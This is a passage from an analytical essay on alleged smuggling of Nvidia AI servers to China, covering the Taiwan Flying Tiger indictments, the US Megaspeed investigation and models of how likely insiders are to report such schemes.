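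In July they allegedly brought in people at three other firms. Lin, a sales manager at Supermicro's Taiwan branch, explained how the review worked so that Flying Tiger could prepare its papers in advance. He also asked Chang, a manager at Nvidia (not the Steven Chang of the New York case), to get Flying Tiger an allocation of servers. Lu, who ran the distributor Albatron, had his company buy the servers and advance the money, which let Flying Tiger avoid a review of where its funds came from. Tsai, a project manager at Chief Telecom, made it look as if Flying Tiger was renting space in the company's data centre.

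On 8 September 2025 Flying Tiger's president signed a statement that his company would use the servers in Taiwan. The site visit took place two days later. Chang, Lin, Lu, the fugitive Chen and a trader named Wang allegedly took part alongside Nvidia and Supermicro employees who knew nothing of the plan. Flying Tiger used a price quotation from Chief Telecom instead of a lease. The group hid the site's lack of electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers. According to The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026), Chang then reported the inspection as complete.

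A technician on that visit might have stopped the sale by asking how much power the rented area had, or by reading the supposed lease. Chief Telecom's other staff could also have stopped it if any of them knew that a customer was claiming space it had not leased. Neither group needed to know about China to see that 130 servers would not fit.

### The colleague who found out

Supermicro agreed to sell all 130 servers, starting with a delivery of two. Flying Tiger's original buyer then ran out of money, and Lu allegedly introduced a buyer in China.

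The trader Wang, who ran the firm Long Wins, had a Chinese customer of his own looking for servers. He asked a friend, also surnamed Wang, who was a sales manager at Supermicro's Taiwan branch. According to UDN's *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴*, the manager searched Supermicro's internal system, saw that Albatron had stock and worked out that Lin was selling servers to China. He used this to pressure Lin for some of the servers for his friend's customer. Lin agreed, fearing that the scheme would be exposed.

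UDN's other report says only that the Supermicro manager hinted to Lin that he knew. According to both reports, he became a defendant because he accepted a share of the business in exchange for his silence. If either report is right, a colleague nobody had recruited discovered the scheme through a routine computer search and then joined it.

Both sales managers also earned bonuses on the orders, so Supermicro unknowingly paid part of their reward for keeping quiet. According to *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人* in the Singaporean newspaper Zaobao, the bonuses came to about $63,000 and $84,000. UDN's figures suggest that the larger one went to Wang. The two Chens allegedly cleared $21.2 million after paying for the servers, or about $287,000 for each of the 74 that were resold.

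| Party | Part in the scheme | Charged? | Knew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, head of Flying Tiger | Planned the resale | Wanted; not indicted by 24 August | Alleged |
| Chen, president of Flying Tiger | Signed the end-user statement | Charged | Alleged |
| Lin, Supermicro Taiwan | Explained the checks; sought an allocation | Charged | Alleged |
| Wang, Supermicro Taiwan | Discovered the sales and took a share | Charged | Alleged |
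| Chang, Nvidia Taiwan | Applied for the allocation; reported the site visit complete | Charged; Nvidia disputes that he knew | Alleged |
| Lu, Albatron | Advanced the money; introduced a Chinese buyer | Charged; confessed | Admitted |
| Tsai, Chief Telecom | Made the rented space look real | Charged | Alleged |
| Wang, Long Wins | Brought in another Chinese buyer | Charged | Alleged |
| Yu, Chance See International | Handled the exports | Charged | Alleged |
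| Ho, Quintai Electronics | Issued false invoices | Charged in the related case | Unclear |
| Other Nvidia and Supermicro staff | Inspected the site | Not accused | Deceived, on the prosecutors' account |
| Companies in Japan and Indonesia | Received servers on the way | Unnamed | Unclear |
| Two Chinese customers | Received 74 servers | Unnamed | Unclear |

### The shipment that customs stopped

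Yu, who ran a customs clearance firm, allegedly handled the exports. On 20 January 2026 he sent 16 servers directly from Taiwan to China. Another 50 went through Indonesia in late January and February. Supermicro delivered the last 64 in March, and eight of those went to Japan, then to Hong Kong on 11 April, then to China. By then Liaw was under arrest and Supermicro's directors were investigating the company's export compliance, but the people moving Flying Tiger's servers kept shipping them.

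The remaining 56 servers were also supposed to go to Japan. Customs officials noticed something irregular and asked for an export permit for strategic high-tech goods. Yu allegedly pasted together pages from Supermicro's website to make supporting documents for the application. The case came out before the permit was issued, and the servers never left Taiwan.

News reports differ on how the investigation started. One UDN report says that Yu's forged application exposed the scheme. Another, *高階AI伺服器輸陸案…檢起訴9人！輝達、美超微台灣分公司都有人成被告*, says the coast guard found that Yu and others were exporting servers with false papers. A report from the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億*, traces the case to a drug investigation. All three accounts may be true, since the coast guard could have come across Yu during a drug case while customs was holding his shipment. None of them mentions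 a tip from an insider.

Investigators then worked backwards along the route from the export papers. They made their first raids on 20 May, and the next day prosecutors said they wanted to detain three people. Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026) called this Taiwan's first crackdown on semiconductor smuggling. The arrests led investigators to Supermicro's Taiwan branch and other Taiwanese companies, and a second round of searches led them to Chang at Nvidia, who is accused of getting the sale approved. They detained him in July, about two months after the first raids.

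Customs deserves credit for the stop, but it had already let through 74 of the 130 servers, including the 16 that went directly to China. Its officers could see the export papers but did not ordinarily have Flying Tiger's statement promising Supermicro that the servers would stay in Taiwan.

### Why the charge is breach of trust

The charges in Keelung are for breach of trust and forgery under the Criminal Code, and none is for breaking export controls. Breach of trust means betraying a duty to someone whose affairs one manages and causing a loss, so the victims here are mainly Nvidia and Supermicro. Prosecutors say the companies suffered damaged reputations, lower share prices and compulsory customs inspections that delayed other deliveries.

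Lin, Lu and Ho also face a charge of aggravated breach of trust under the Securities and Exchange Act. Ho, a friend of Lin's, allegedly gave Lu four false invoices that helped take about NT$39 million (roughly $1.2 million) out of Albatron. Anyone checking Albatron's accounts could have questioned these invoices without knowing of any link to smuggled chips.

Prosecutors have asked for five years in prison, the maximum, for Chang, Lin and both Wangs. They want three years for Tsai and Flying Tiger's president, and 18 months for Yu. They have asked for a lighter sentence for Lu, who confessed and cooperated. His only known help, like Sun's, came after investigators had the case.

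Nvidia disputes the central claim about its employee. It said it had investigated thoroughly and found no sign that he knew of any diversion by employees of other firms, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in World Journal's *Nvidia員工涉轉賣高階伺服器 基檢：無官員關切*. Prosecutors call Chang the "core figure" who got the B300s released, and say he hid that Flying Tiger lacked money and that a Chinese company paid. If they can prove he knew who paid, Nvidia's account will be hard to sustain.

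The disagreement could matter in court, because a defence lawyer can point out that Nvidia, the employer whose trust Chang allegedly betrayed, does not think he knew. Nvidia told PBS in August that it would work with the Taiwanese authorities. According to The Next Web, it has also removed more than half of its Asian customers from the whitelist. This suggests that it no longer trusted the list much.

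### What an insider changes

Smugglers without help inside the maker have to fool the whole company. In the Georgia case, a signed certificate did not get the order past the chip manufacturer's own check. In the Flying Tiger and New York cases, the insiders who would have been hardest to deceive allegedly helped deceive their colleagues. Lin allegedly told Flying Tiger what the reviewers would ask, and Chang allegedly reported that the site had passed. In New York, Liaw and Chang could allegedly respond from inside the company when a shipment was put on hold.

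But smugglers who recruited an insider still had to deceive the insider's employer. Nvidia and Supermicro both had to approve the Taiwanese sale, in Taiwan and in the United States, and most of the people involved were presumably honest. Even with a board member on their side, the New York defendants needed false leases and thousands of dummy servers to satisfy Supermicro's auditors. Each deception took more work by more people, and some of it left physical evidence.

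An insider's colleagues can also look up his orders. A forwarder in Kuala Lumpur sees one set of crates, but a colleague can see the customer's history, the distributor's stock and who is pushing for a sale. Supermicro's compliance team noticed Company-1's growth that way, and Wang found Lin's sales with a search.

Neither discovery is known to have led to a report to the authorities, and the reasons were probably different. The compliance team raised its concerns inside a company where one of the alleged smugglers sat on the board. A confidential line to BIS, with protection from dismissal, might have helped someone there. If the charges are right, Wang faced no such obstacle to reporting Lin to his employer or the police, but preferred to have a share.

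## Megaspeed and the dispute over stalled investigations

No insider is publicly known to have reported the Supermicro or Flying Tiger sales to the authorities. US officials noticed Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power from data centres in South-East Asia, without an insider's help. They had a lead by 2024, and people have since argued over what they did with it. By early December 2026 prosecutors had announced no charges against the company, which denies wrongdoing.

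### What Megaspeed bought, and for whom

Megaspeed dates from 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, set up a unit in Singapore. Suspicions about the company first became public in October 2025, when the New York Times reported that US officials were looking into it. According to Shilov's summary of the newspaper's investigation, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and had allegedly re-exported them to China or let Chinese companies use them.

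Later figures are much larger. According to Gupta's *US Commerce Secretary Lutnick denies blocking Nvidia chip smuggling probes*, CBS puts the purchases at up to $13 billion worth of servers. Reuters reviewed internal documents that record $13.3 billion in contracts, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. The documents cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, including deposits, loans and data-centre agreements as well as equipment orders, so Megaspeed may have received less than $13 billion worth of machines.

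The equipment came at least partly through Nvidia's server-making partners. Some of the largest entries in the documents involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. One is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, or about $3.45 million each. That is roughly twelve times the price of a server in the Earthmade order, so each system is probably a full rack. Another is a refundable $2.12 billion deposit for 615 systems. Both entries amended an existing agreement to supply computing power, which suggests Apex was paying to use the machines rather than own them.

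### Renting a chip and shipping it

Alibaba's engineers in China could use a server in Malaysia remotely without moving it to China, and American law allowed much of this business until the November 2026 rule. Finding a Megaspeed server in a Chinese data centre might therefore prove smuggling, but Alibaba's remote use of a Megaspeed data centre would not. The documents Reuters reviewed don't show any hardware reaching China, identify the end users, or show whether Chinese firms used the machines remotely. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in breach of US rules.

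Some published figures blur this distinction. The Information reported that at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips had ended up with Chinese companies since 2023 through firms linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. CBS News repeated the estimate and said it came from sources close to her. "Ended up with" could describe chips in a rented rack in Johor or chips shipped to Shenzhen, and only the shipments would clearly have broken the older rules.

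A sale to Megaspeed might also have been illegal because of who owned the company. If 7Road or another Chinese firm was still the ultimate parent when Megaspeed took delivery, the rule on Chinese-owned buyers required a licence even for servers that never left Malaysia.

Malaysia has required a permit to export AI chips only since July 2025, so whether an export broke that rule depends on its date. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents space in data centres there and does not need a permit to import AI chips, according to the trade ministry's statement in Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. The ministry says it never gave Speedmatrix an export permit and is working with customs to find out whether any of the chips left the country.

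This affects what an employee could usefully report. A Megaspeed engineer who knew that most of the work came from Alibaba might have thought it embarrassing for an American supplier, but would have had nothing clearly illegal to report to BIS. A warehouse worker who saw racks leave for Hong Kong would have had much more useful information.

### The official timeline

The Commerce and Justice departments gave their account in a joint statement dated 16 November 2026. They do not usually discuss open investigations, and explained that they wanted to correct inaccurate reports. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the steps:

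- **2024:** Commerce opened an inquiry after its own monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity.
- **May 2025:** Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers made an end-use check in person and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the departments call the chief executive.
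- **Afterwards:** The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

On this account, the case began with officials watching trade rather than with a tip. That is good evidence that the government can find a suspicious buyer without an informant, though "monitoring" is vague and officials would have reason not to mention a confidential source.

The departments did not say when Justice took over, or why Megaspeed was still free to buy American goods. Instead, they pointed to their wider record, saying that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into chip smuggling under the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The six are probably the five prosecutions of front companies and resellers plus the Supermicro case, which together have 17 defendants if Alan Hsu's company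 counts as one. None of these defendants is from Megaspeed. Commerce also claimed an eighteen-fold rise in penalties compared with the Biden years but gave no figures, as *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, pointed out.

### The "no sell" list and the chips that kept arriving

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, explained the June 2025 decision. Nvidia staff had visited a Megaspeed data centre, and some Megaspeed employees did not want them to examine its systems, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then put Megaspeed on the list. By mid-2025, this Nvidia customer was also under federal investigation.

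Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Bloomberg in November 2025 that the company had found "no diversion" to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He told senators that he had known of government investigations into Megaspeed since sometime in 2024, but could not recall when he heard about the list. He said the 2025 statement was truthful because Nvidia's own inquiries had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

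Nvidia checked 12 sites, owned by eight companies in three countries, and sent the inventories to BIS. Bloomberg compared the totals with trade records and found that Nvidia had left out 50,000 chips its partners had sold to Megaspeed, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. When the reporters asked about the difference, Nvidia said it had since found the missing hardware in other Megaspeed warehouses, but would not say how many chips were there.

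Two of the eight data centre operators also told Bloomberg that they did not have Megaspeed's hardware. This could be innocent, since an operator may know a tenant under another name. Still, the operators answered when asked, without an award or a promise of protection.

The list did not stop the deliveries either. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors in November 2025, worth about $787 million. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, has asked whether Nvidia's ban covered Speedmatrix and another subsidiary, PT Megaspeed International. If it did not, the group could have kept buying under those names. The chips might also have come from orders a server maker accepted before June.

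Nvidia's statements about the ban are hard to reconcile. In mid-November 2025 the company said it had asked the US government whether it had to stop doing business with Megaspeed and had been told no. By then Megaspeed had been on the "no sell" list for five months. In about August 2026 Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang, according to a person familiar with the call, but that publicity began four months after the ban. In November 2026 Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, a status that Nvidia generally withdraws from companies it no longer supplies.

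A private ban also leaves other sellers uninformed. Legal 500 notes that it comes with no public notice, so a reseller that screens its customers against government lists will not find it. The published accounts do not show whether Nvidia told BIS in June 2025 why it had imposed the ban. If it did, American chips kept reaching a customer for at least five months after a company in the supply chain had reported it as suspicious.

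Lawmakers who questioned Teter in private on 2 December came away doubting that anyone at Nvidia was responsible for export controls. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had named Teter as the person responsible, but Teter had said it was not really him, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said Teter often gave detailed answers about Nvidia's customers and their ties to the Chinese government. If he is right, Nvidia's legal department knew a good deal about its buyers, even if the chief executive did not. Nvidia says it has a team working to keep its products from smugglers, and it recently formed a committee to oversee export controls.

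### Nvidia's lawyer and the inquiry

In the summer of 2025, police in Singapore questioned Alice Huang and stopped her from leaving the country. Teter then called Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, to ask whether his bureau had been involved, according to Bloomberg's sources. BIS had not been involved. Jensen Huang was in a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation) at the time, which gave Nvidia's contact with the investigators the appearance of a conflict of interest, although Nvidia says Teter did not know about the relationship.

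In August Teter also emailed the BIS investigators to ask for a meeting, writing that Kessler had allowed him to contact them. The agents declined. Agents often speak to the lawyers of a company involved in a case, but these agents were alarmed that Teter had invoked their superior. Some feared that the contact could compromise the inquiry, particularly because they had not ruled Nvidia out as a subject, according to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*, which relays a New York Times report of 9 November 2026. Some officials thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia broke government procedure and might taint the case, according to the Times passage reprinted in Drudge Retort's *Commerce Dept. Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention*.

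The agents forwarded the email to Kessler, who told them hours later to keep handling the case by the book. There is no evidence that he told them to share information or change their findings, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*. Commerce officials discussed the exchange internally and told other agencies about it. Late in 2025, the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work.

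The New York Times did not establish that Nvidia influenced the transfer of the case from Commerce to Justice, although headlines about the report implied that Nvidia had stopped an investigation. Justice may instead have taken the case to protect it from Nvidia's influence. The transfer may also have had no connection with the email, since Justice normally joins a BIS inquiry once it becomes criminal. A later report, WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), supports the view that Justice is pursuing the matter. It quotes a person who said that Justice has sent Nvidia subpoenas about chip smuggling, some of them months old, and that investigators do not regard Nvidia as a target.

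The transfer still had a drawback, because BIS can restrict a company's purchases without proving a crime, while a criminal case takes longer. Bloomberg's sources say BIS had enough evidence to act but has made no progress since the pause.

They also describe limits that Kessler's bureau placed on its staff in the weeks after Teter's call. Employees had to send every request to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval, a rule that applied to no other company. They were also barred from mentioning Megaspeed or Speedmatrix in messages to outsiders. It is unclear whether Teter had asked Kessler for any such limits. A bureau might want a single channel to a company so important to trade policy, but a ban on naming the suspect would make it hard to ask a freight forwarder or a landlord about its servers.

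Nvidia says it contacts officials to answer their questions, pass on what it has learned and ask for guidance, and that it tries to resolve claims of diversion quickly. A BIS spokesperson said the bureau conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book" and that enforcement is "at an all-time high".

### Fifty or sixty other cases

In the broadest allegation, a source told CBS that between 50 and 60 BIS investigations into Nvidia chips and outside firms were "macheted down" after repeated meetings between Commerce officials and Nvidia executives, including Jensen Huang and Teter. NDTV Profit attributes the number to one person familiar with the department. CBS spoke to four people about stalled cases, but the count seems to come from that one person, and nobody has published a list of the cases or their outcomes.

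Lutnick answered "Fake News!" on social media, and his spokesman had already denied any interference. Nvidia did not respond to CBS.

A former law enforcement official told CBS that the Supermicro inquiry began as an export enforcement case rather than at the FBI, and that agents normally bring in the FBI only when they face serious obstacles. The case led to an indictment, and Commerce counts such indictments as proof of vigorous enforcement. If CBS's sources are right, at least one of those indictments exists because agents bypassed their superiors, so the number of defendants doesn't show whether investigations were stalled.

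A case could also have stalled without interference, because BIS was backlogged and losing staff. In August 2025, the month of Teter's email, thousands of export licence applications were stuck at BIS, and a US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). The applications covered sensors and sonar for Latin America as well as chips for China. Staff complained that Kessler micromanaged, and he had asked them to limit contact with companies in general. Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled employees left within 18 months, including the bureau's main experts on chips and diversion. The post of top deputy for export enforcement was vacant in November 2026.

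Some cases would stall in an office in that condition even if nobody tried to stop them. The reported rule about Nvidia is harder to explain that way, because it singled out one company. The office's condition and deliberate interference could both have played a part. BIS could help settle this by publishing how many cases it opened and closed each quarter, with those involving Nvidia's customers counted separately. Lutnick may also have to address the matter under oath. The Senate Banking Committee voted to subpoena him if he did not appear voluntarily, and he agreed to a public hearing on 17 December.

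### Thirteen months without a listing

The clearest public sign of inaction is the 410 days Commerce went without adding any organisations to the Entity List, between the additions of 9 October 2025 and those of 23 November 2026. The Federal Register had not shown a year without additions since 2008. Lutnick took office in February 2025, eight months before the October additions, so some reports are wrong to say that his department went 18 months without a listing.

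Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Apex and Speedmatrix. BIS will by default refuse any licence to supply them, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The listing came two weeks after the scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship put Megaspeed on front pages, and at least 22 months after Commerce opened its inquiry.

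Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, and that Commerce "has the pen". Axios's sources, as relayed by RedState's *Nvidia China Chip Scandal* (2026), said that Donald Trump had approved action on diversion three times, in May, August and November 2026, and that Lutnick had stalled each time. In the November meeting, Lutnick allegedly argued that new controls would start a trade war with China. A Commerce spokesperson denied that a reported confrontation between Lutnick and Bessent took place.

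The trade-war argument, if he made it, points to a motive other than helping Nvidia. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), a Reuters report, also points to one, because it says the government had held off listing the AI company DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT as well. Keeping CXMT off the list had no obvious benefit for Nvidia. A general freeze on measures that might anger Beijing would explain why nothing happened to Megaspeed, but not why BIS staff had to clear their questions to Nvidia with Kessler.

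The criminal inquiry is a weak excuse for the delay. Prosecutors sometimes ask other agencies to hold back to avoid alerting a suspect, but BIS agents had visited Megaspeed and questioned Alice Huang in June 2025, so the company already knew of the suspicions 17 months before the listing.

Megaspeed presents the absence of charges as vindication. It says inspections by Nvidia and by the US and Malaysian authorities found no violations, and that Singapore ended its diversion inquiry in 2026 without action against it. Reuters still described the Singaporean authorities as investigating the company in December. If Megaspeed is right about the facts, the officials who investigated it slowly did no harm to the export controls, but they could have cleared the company and did not.

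### What a would-be informant would make of it

Officials had their own lead in the Megaspeed case and allegedly failed to follow it to a result. Nobody has shown that they ignored an informant, but someone deciding whether to report a smuggler will probably not care much about the difference.

Under the award bill, an informant gets nothing unless BIS collects a fine. In the earlier example of a $100 million diversion, the smallest award on a maximum fine was $20 million. An insider who thinks a report has an even chance of producing that fine can value the report at $10 million. One who has read about Megaspeed and puts the chance at one in ten would value it at $2 million. Both face the same risks, such as losing a job or angering a former partner, and the harm may come years before any payment.

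Teter's email also raises a concern about secrecy, although nothing indicates that he sought or received an informant's name. An Nvidia employee who had told BIS about a customer would have learned from the newspapers that the company's top lawyer had asked to meet the investigators, citing their boss's permission. The agents' refusal might reassure that employee somewhat.

Inaction also weakens fear of arrest, which can lead a participant to talk first even without an award. Participants have less reason to expect arrest when they see a suspected company import $787 million worth of chips in a single month, five months after federal agents visited it. However, the 17 defendants are evidence that the government does prosecute, and a small reseller in California would be unwise to assume that it will treat him like one of Nvidia's biggest customers.

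An informant can also bypass BIS and call the FBI, as BIS's own agents allegedly did. In Singapore, an informant can go to the police, who acted within weeks in the server case.

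## How many took part, how many knew, and who reported: the cases compared

The nine cases allow a rough count of the people who knew enough to report a scheme. Charging papers rarely give exact numbers, so the table counts a plural such as "brokers" as two people.

In the column for people who knew, the lower figure counts people whom charges or guilty pleas describe as knowing participants. The higher figure adds one person for each party whose knowledge is unclear, or two if the party is a group of unknown size. Firms that prosecutors describe as deceived, such as Dell, add no one to either figure. "Fronts" means front companies.

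| Case | Value | Resellers and fronts | Shippers | Other parties | People charged | People who knew | First exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars | 1 | 2 or more | Chip suppliers; payers in Hong Kong and China | 2 | 2–8 | Not public |
| Janford Realtor | $3.89 million in wire transfers | 2 | 2 or more | Other sellers; senders of the money | 4 | 4–10 | Not public |
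| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million | 3 or more | 1 or more | Warehouses, relabelling workers, inspectors, a Chinese AI company | 3 | 9–19 | Not public |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | $170 million ordered, none shipped | 3 | None | Seller; chip manufacturer; possible partners | 3 | 3–10 | Not public |
| Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million | 1–2 | 2–4 | Server makers; a buyer in China | 1 | 3–9 | Not public |
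| Singapore servers | $390 million | 6 | Not public | Dell, Supermicro, Asus; recipients in Malaysia | 5 | 4–10 | Anonymous tip, from an insider or an outsider |
| Supermicro and Company-1 | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million sent to China | 1 | 1 or more | Brokers, suppliers of dummies, an auditor | 3 | 8–14 | Not public |
| Flying Tiger | 130 servers bought, 74 diverted | 3–5 | 1 or more | Nvidia, Supermicro, Chief Telecom | 9 | 9–14 | Customs, coast guard or a drug inquiry |
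| Megaspeed | Up to $13.3 billion in contracts, diversion unproven | 3–7, all linked | Not public | Server makers; eight data centre operators | 0 | Unknown | Official monitoring |

The values measure different things. Janford's value is the money the defendants allegedly received from China, according to The Western Journal's *DOJ Announces Charges Against 3 Chinese Men Accused of Trying to Smuggle*. The article also confirms that officials blocked the export of Janford's H200s. The Gatekeeper ring wanted about 7,000 chips, according to The Wire China, but Epoch AI counts only 1,776 as having reached China, based on Hsu's plea deal.

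The Commerce and Justice departments count 17 defendants across six investigations, or about 2.8 per investigation, and one of the 17 is probably Hsu's company rather than a person. But prosecutors' accounts of the six American prosecutions in the table imply at least 29 knowing participants and allow for as many as 70, or roughly five to twelve per case.

The official count leaves out uncharged accomplices, people abroad whom American agents can't easily arrest, and everyone who took part unknowingly, so it is a minimum for the number of people involved. It is a minimum for the number who knew only if the charges hold up, and most of these defendants have not been convicted.

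No case is publicly known to have begun with an insider's report. However, officials have not said how six of the cases began, and the Singapore tip may have come from an insider. Only Flying Tiger and Megaspeed are known to have begun without one. Even if insiders started half of all cases, two cases picked at random would both have begun without an insider a quarter of the time. Officials also have more reason to hide an informant than a customs inspection, so the cases with known origins probably make insider reports look rarer than they are.

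In the Supermicro case, officials may have had early reason to doubt the customer. Epoch AI mentions that BIS put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment, but a summary of the indictment attributes the holds to Supermicro's own compliance team.

### Parties used and parties needed

Counting companies can exaggerate how many people might disclose a scheme. The six companies that Singapore's prosecutors have charged represent three groups of people. Three of the companies are in Alan Wei's group, Shi Bingzhe was a senior officer of two, and Li Ming controlled the last. In the American cases, Hao Global was Hsu's own company, and Ho and Li allegedly controlled Janford.

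In the Flying Tiger scheme, by contrast, the nine people who allegedly knew worked at seven separate firms, including Nvidia, Supermicro and a data centre operator. Most had colleagues outside the scheme who could have asked what they were doing, and one colleague did find out.

Accounts of the same case can differ on how many firms took part. In the Supermicro case, the Justice Department says a logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes, while Fox News' *Feds charge 3 in $2.5b scheme to smuggle US AI tech* says Company-1 repacked them. If Company-1 did the work itself, one fewer outside firm had something to report.

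The schemes also used more people than a diversion needs. Someone has to lie to the seller and send the goods on, and one person can do both. Lui allegedly placed the Earthmade order and, with a co-conspirator, shipped the servers. In principle, he could have needed only a buyer in China and several firms that believed his paperwork.

The $120 million order for H100s through a Malaysian broker came close to this minimum. The Information puts it at 300 servers with eight chips each. Several employees of the buyer, an appliance company, must have known about the purchase, because someone had to approve and pay the $120 million. But they were in China, which does not treat such purchases as a crime.

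The larger networks seem to have grown mainly because sellers checked them. Flying Tiger had to get onto a whitelist and pass a site visit, so it allegedly recruited people at Nvidia, Supermicro and Chief Telecom. In the New York case, the network allegedly needed a friendly auditor, false leases and thousands of dummy servers to get through the audits and the BIS visit. The site visit in Taiwan didn't stop the sale, but because of the plan to get past it, more people had something they could report.

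The Supermicro manager Wang and his friend at Long Wins allegedly joined the Flying Tiger scheme only because Wang had found out about it, so at least two of the nine people who allegedly knew were not needed for the original plan.

The value of a scheme's exports is a poor guide to how many people took part. Earthmade's alleged exports of more than $300 million required as few as three knowing participants, while Flying Tiger involved nine in exporting 130 servers. Part of the difference may be that Taiwanese prosecutors described the Flying Tiger case more fully. A trial in California could identify more participants in the Earthmade case.

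How the goods move also affects who can notice the smuggling. Citing unnamed sources, The Information reported that DeepSeek had used Blackwell chips that smugglers first installed in data centres outside China, then dismantled and shipped after the sites passed inspection, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). If the report is accurate, the technicians saw newly inspected servers being taken apart, which a forwarder handling sealed crates would not have seen.

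### The chance that at least one person talks

Suppose each knowing participant has the same chance, q, of reporting the scheme at some point in its life, and that they decide independently. One person stays silent with chance 1 − q, and all n of them stay silent with chance (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one reports is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 5 per cent, the chance of an inside report is 14 per cent for three people, 40 per cent for ten and 64 per cent for twenty. Using the lower counts in the table, the chance would be 10 per cent for ALX and 37 per cent for Operation Gatekeeper. Nobody has measured q for chip smugglers, so these figures show how the risk grows with the number of people involved, but not how large it is.

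If the charges are right, the eight cases other than Megaspeed had at least 42 knowing participants in total. If each had a 5 per cent chance of reporting, about two would have reported on average, and the chance that none did would be 12 per cent. There could easily have been two informants in the six cases where it is not public how the case began, so the evidence is compatible with a reporting rate of 5 per cent and also with one close to zero.

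The formula's weakest assumption is that each person decides independently whether to report. Prosecutors have charged five people in Singapore, and five independent decisions give a 23 per cent chance of a report. If the three Aperia executives would either all report or all stay silent, they count as one decision. That leaves three decisions in total, and the chance falls to 14 per cent.

Family ties can have the same effect. Neither Li's wife nor the nominee shareholder close to him faces a publicly reported charge. But if both knew about a scheme and would follow his lead, adding them would leave the chance at 14 per cent. Counting all seven people separately would raise it to 30 per cent.

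Shell companies cause the largest error in estimates based on the number of firms. One man who owns six shells makes a single decision about whether to report, so the chance of a report is still 5 per cent. Counting the shells as six independent companies would put it at 26 per cent.

People who have broken the law together may also share a reason to keep quiet, even if they dislike each other. If everyone in half of all schemes has signed something incriminating and will never talk, while each person in the other half has a 10 per cent chance of talking, each person's average chance of talking is still 5 per cent. But the overall chance that someone reports a scheme falls from 40 to 33 per cent with ten people, and from 64 to 44 per cent with twenty. It can never exceed 50 per cent, however many people take part.

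Reports also need follow-up from officials. If each person in a ten-person scheme has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, and officials follow up only half the reports they receive, the chance of exposure from inside falls from 40 per cent to 22 per cent. Letting half the reports stall therefore helps smugglers about as much as halving their accomplices' willingness to report.

### A leak model made for larger secrets

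There is a published attempt to measure how often conspirators talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, a paper in the journal PLoS ONE, wanted to know whether thousands of people could have faked the moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer. His model gives the chance L that a conspiracy has failed after t years:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

N is the number of conspirators, p is the chance per year that a given conspirator leaks the secret, and φ is the expected number of fatal leaks per year. A leak can be deliberate or accidental, but the model excludes discovery by outsiders. Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed.

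| Secret | People assumed to know | Years to exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, which left syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Faulty FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

To get these rates, he assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved the equation for p. For the moon landings and the other theories, he used the lowest rate, which makes exposure less likely. At that rate, a conspiracy of about 2,500 people would still have a 5 per cent risk of exposure within five years.

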